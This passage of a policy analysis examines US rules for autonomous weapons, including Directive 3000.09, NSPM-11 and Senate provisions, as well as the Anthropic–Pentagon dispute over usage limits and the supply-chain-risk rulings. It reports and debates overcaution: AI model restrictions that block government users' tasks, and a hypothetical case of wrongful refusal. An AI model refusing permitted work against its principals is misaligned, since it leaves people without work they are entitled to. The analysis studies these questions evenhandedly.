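- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against urgent or mass attacks by engaging objects
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by engaging objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

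The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. But the waiver covers only the reviews, so the general duties to test the weapon and to allow human judgement still apply.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. Lawfare cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that no weapon was then known to have gone through one, and Lawfare found no evidence that this had changed. The Pentagon would not comment when DefenseScoop (2023) asked about specific weapons. Officials may have privately rejected several designs, or may never have had to consider one.

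### A defensive gun and a drone that searches for targets

Suppose the Army wants a gun to protect a base from attack drones. Once a sergeant switches it on, it finds approaching drones and fires at them by itself, while the sergeant watches and can stop it. Suppose the Army also wants a drone that flies to an area, searches for rocket launchers and attacks any it finds. Nobody can contact the drone after launch.

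| Question | Gun at the base | Drone searching for launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Does it select and engage targets by itself? | Yes | Yes |
| Can an operator stop an engagement? | Yes | No |
| Does an exemption apply? | Yes, for supervised defence of a base with people in it | No |
| Who approves development and fielding? | Officials in the ordinary procurement process | Three senior officials each time |
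| Do the testing and legal duties apply? | Yes | Yes |

The Pentagon is supposed to document why the gun is exempt, before development and again before fielding. If the Army later wants the gun to fire at people climbing the fence, the exemption no longer applies, because it covers only firing at objects. The exemption would also lapse if the Army moved the gun to a depot where nobody works.

The exemption depends on the gun's purpose and the short time available, and does not mean that mistakes are unlikely. A crewed aircraft seems to count as an object, so the exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, the kind of system that shot down friendly jets in 2003.

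Hegseth has since tried to get weapons like this gun into use faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on counter-drone systems that he signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The Pentagon says the memo leaves the rules for operational use unchanged. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

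Avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense if the two uses are the same, but a gun that was safe at a desert outpost could be a serious danger next to an airport.

The drone must go through the longer review process because its target is a type of object, which the directive does not accept as an operator's selection. The reviewers would have to ask how many civilian vehicles are likely to be in the search area, what the drone does if it finds nothing, and whether its clock and navigation will keep it within the commander's limits. If they approve it for launchers in open desert and the Army then wants to use it against lorries in a town, it would almost certainly need new reviews, because both the targets and the surroundings have changed.

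The Army could avoid senior review by having a pilot mark each launcher in the drone's video, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. But the drone would still need approval if engineers left the search mode in the software as an option, because the exemption covers only weapons without any such mode. A reviewer would therefore have to examine the code as well as the aircraft.

### From the April doctrine to NSPM-11

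The Joint Staff's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, includes a new chapter on the future. According to Bloomberg, the chapter describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the action is an attack, this describes a human on the loop. But "actions" could also mean pointing a camera at a road or requesting another satellite image, and the published quotations don't make clear which is meant.

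The doctrine does not approve any particular weapon. It recognises that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them. An appendix warns that automation is no replacement for human thinking. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, so outsiders cannot check how these warnings fit with the chapter on autonomy.

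A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That statement seems inconsistent with Aegis in Auto-Special or Patriot in automatic mode, unless the official meant only newer machine-learning software.

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No public report of a new directive had turned up by early December, so the 2023 edition is the latest one publicly known. The Pentagon may have finished the update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, and NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex.

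NSPM-11 gives some idea of what an update would contain. It calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. That definition doesn't require anyone to approve an attack beforehand, so a supervisor with a stop button could satisfy it, and perhaps so could an officer who only corrects the software after a bad strike.

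### The Senate's provisions for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would put the main parts of the directive into law. It keeps the phrase about appropriate levels of judgement and adds a requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association lists what the systems would need:

- supervision by human operators, with enough data to monitor the system
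- a way to intervene or end an engagement
- a fail-safe that enables manual control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

The records would help with cases like Minab, where outsiders still do not know what the reviewers saw. The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository included the number of engagements too, the Pentagon could begin to estimate error rates.

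A strict reading of the requirements for supervision and intervention would rule out the drone that nobody can contact. Yet the committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Lawyers might reconcile the two by counting the choice of area and target type as supervision, but it is hard to see how anyone could intervene without a communications link.

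The bill gives the Pentagon's operational testing office an important role in checking these weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. If that leaves too few testers, the legal duty to test thoroughly won't accomplish much.

These provisions are not law and, like the bill's nuclear clause, depend on a compromise between the House and Senate that negotiators had not finished by early December. If the bill fails, similar language in the directive will remain in force, unless the Pentagon has already replaced the directive.

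### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced on 30 September that he wanted a new military command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. The Pentagon calls the preparatory work Project Agincourt. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability. The Pentagon plans to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up a component of the command.

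It is unclear how much the Pentagon can do without Congress. Vincent writes that a new command of this kind must be authorised by law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* states that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress. It adds that the Senate would have to confirm the command's four-star commander and that the planned budget and buying powers may need legislation. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command with more limited buying powers. Under the November memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act.

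The published plans cover buying, training and organisation, and do not change who must approve an autonomous weapon. But the command could greatly increase the number of weapons that need approval. The Army alone plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal 2028. If dozens of designs arrive in a year, the same few officials will have to review them all and may have as little time for each design as the people who approve targets have for each target.

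### An opponent who does not wait

The best argument for delegating more decisions to software is that an opponent without a human check can fire first. Suppose two missile vehicles detect each other at the same moment, and a missile takes 20 seconds to travel between them. One vehicle's software fires after 5 seconds. The other waits for an officer, who takes 30 seconds to approve. The first missile arrives after 25 seconds, so the officer dies before giving the order.

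A human check costs its side the shot whenever:

time to approve > enemy's decision time + flight time of the enemy's missile

If the missile needed 60 seconds instead of 20, the officer could fire in time, though both vehicles would probably be lost. A better sensor can also help. If the officer's side detected the enemy ten seconds earlier, its missile would leave 20 seconds after the enemy detected its vehicle, just before the enemy's missile arrived. But an army can't count on seeing the enemy first, and one that keeps losing these encounters may soon run out of vehicles. The disadvantage grows when one officer has to approve fire against many targets at once.

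The April doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason the United States may need completely autonomous systems, and NSPM-11 describes competitors as using AI with little regard for human oversight. Neither document gives public evidence of how often an enemy has won an engagement by taking a person out of the decision. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently chose its own target, but jamming explains its autonomy at least as well as a need for speed does.

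Many strikes involve no race of this kind. The school in Minab was on a list of planned targets, and the men on the lists in Gaza were often at home asleep, so another hour of checking would not have let an enemy shoot first.

The harm from an error can also outweigh the time an army saved. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, the Air Force's restrictions left the batteries almost useless for the rest of the war. In a letter to Hegseth about the rewriting of the directive, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that the United States could lose its bases or its right to fly over a country if an accident killed allied civilians. An enemy who understood this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident, and Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied that possibility.

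Fast responses on both sides can also turn an accident into a battle. If two countries faced each other for 100 days with weapons that fire back automatically, and each side's system had a one in 1,000 chance per day of firing by mistake, the chance of at least one accidental exchange would be about 18%. These numbers are invented, and the systems might stop after one shot. But leaders have less chance to find out that the first shot was a mistake if their weapons fire back instantly.

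Speed in battle is therefore a good reason to delegate when the enemy's weapon leaves too little time for a person to decide, but it is a poor argument against Directive 3000.09. The directive's reviews take place months or years before a battle, so they do not slow an engagement. The directive also already allows fully autonomous weapons, and it exempts from review many of the defensive ones that need to be fastest. A stronger complaint would be that the reviews delay new weapons while an opponent updates its own every week. That may be true, but the Pentagon has published nothing about how long a review takes. If reviews take too long, more reviewers and clear deadlines would help without weakening the tests.

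### The limits Anthropic wanted

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government customers. That September it insisted that the models be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. This is the company's own account, from a court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

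According to Bloomberg, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better testing of present models could support or refute the first claim, but the second could hold even if models became very reliable.

It is unclear which weapons Anthropic's limit would have covered, because the published accounts of the dispute use "fully autonomous weapons" and "lethal autonomous warfare" without defining them. Under the Pentagon's definition, a supervised gun that shoots down drones is an autonomous weapon, yet few people object to it. If Anthropic meant only weapons that nobody can stop, the limit would have allowed the gun but not the drone searching for launchers.

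The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military operations. Voters can remove a president, and the president can dismiss a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. A commander also needs to know before a mission whether a tool will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". His office is one of three that must approve an autonomous weapon before development under the 2023 directive.

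Anthropic's position also has a reasonable defence. Suppliers know the weaknesses of their products, and a company may refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and the Arms Control Association reports that it has since adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The dispute became much more serious because the Pentagon did more than decline to buy.

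### The blacklisting and the courts

On 4 March 2026, four days after the war with Iran began, Hegseth notified Anthropic that he had designated it a supply chain risk. This procurement law label lets the government keep a supplier out of its systems. The designation also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

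Hegseth had used two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | Judge Rita Lin, in California, rules that the Pentagon violated Anthropic's right to free speech and strikes down one designation |
| 25 September | The federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the appeals court to rehear the case |
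| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI policy.

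Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that any contractor could now have to accept the secretary's demands or be labelled a national security threat.

The disagreement is partly about the word "manipulate" in the statute. The majority read it broadly, to include arranging or controlling how a product works, whatever the motive. This makes some sense for a commander, because a system that will not work causes the same problem whether the supplier is hostile or cautious. But a published restriction is a very different risk from a hidden fault, because a buyer can test for the restriction and plan around it.

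The two rulings can coexist because they concern different laws. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the administration maintains this case raises no broadly significant legal question. As of Morse's article, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case.

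Neither court had to decide whether a language model is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. The appeals court could uphold the designation without finding that Anthropic's limits were unwise.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

NSPM-11, which Trump signed three months after the designation, extends the Pentagon's objection across the national security establishment. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

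Part of this is sound engineering. If the supplier replaces a model after testers approve it, the test results may no longer apply. A ship's crew would want the same protection for its radar software.

The clause is less clear about restrictions already in the model when the government receives it. A model that has always refused a certain request has not been modified, but officials could argue that the refusal prevents the model's use. The memorandum does not explicitly require suppliers to remove all such restrictions.

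NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. This also applies to subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report to the White House within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the memorandum also replaces President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI.

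### Contract, training and the weapon's controls

The dispute involved limits in the contract and in the model's training. A weapon can also have limits in its own controls, such as the key on an Aegis ship or software that blocks a firing signal. Different people can change each kind of limit.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | What it does when someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The supplier and the government, by agreement | Gives the supplier grounds to object, sue or end the service |
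| Model's training | The supplier, or the government if it has the model and the right and skill to retrain it | May make the model refuse a request |
| Weapon's controls | The armed forces and the engineers who work for them, after testing | Blocks the shot, if the controls have the right information |

Suppose the contract forbids using a model for fully autonomous attacks. An officer asks the model to read intelligence reports and list the coordinates of rocket launchers, and other software sends the list straight to drones that attack without approval. The contract does not stop the drones, and the supplier may never learn about the attack, especially if it is classified.

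The model might not refuse either, because a request for coordinates looks the same whether the list goes to an analyst or a drone. It can apply its restriction only if it has information about where its answer is going. It might also wrongly refuse to help an officer check whether a building is a school because the request mentions a strike.

A control in the weapon works at the moment of release, whichever model proposed the target. It could block any shot that a person has not authorised. The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto does not apply, because the government decides how the control works. Wei and Shu make a similar proposal to put commercial models under state-controlled software.

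However, someone who distrusts the government's own limits would see this as a weakness, because the armed forces can loosen their own controls. The 2023 directive requires a commander in the field to get senior approval before modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. A supplier's restriction is one of the few that officials cannot remove by themselves, though they can now exclude the supplier.

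Congress could set limits that neither a company nor a defense secretary could change alone. The Senate committee's requirements for human intervention and records would set some of these limits, and they would apply to every supplier's model. They would also have the approval of elected representatives, unlike a company's usage policy.
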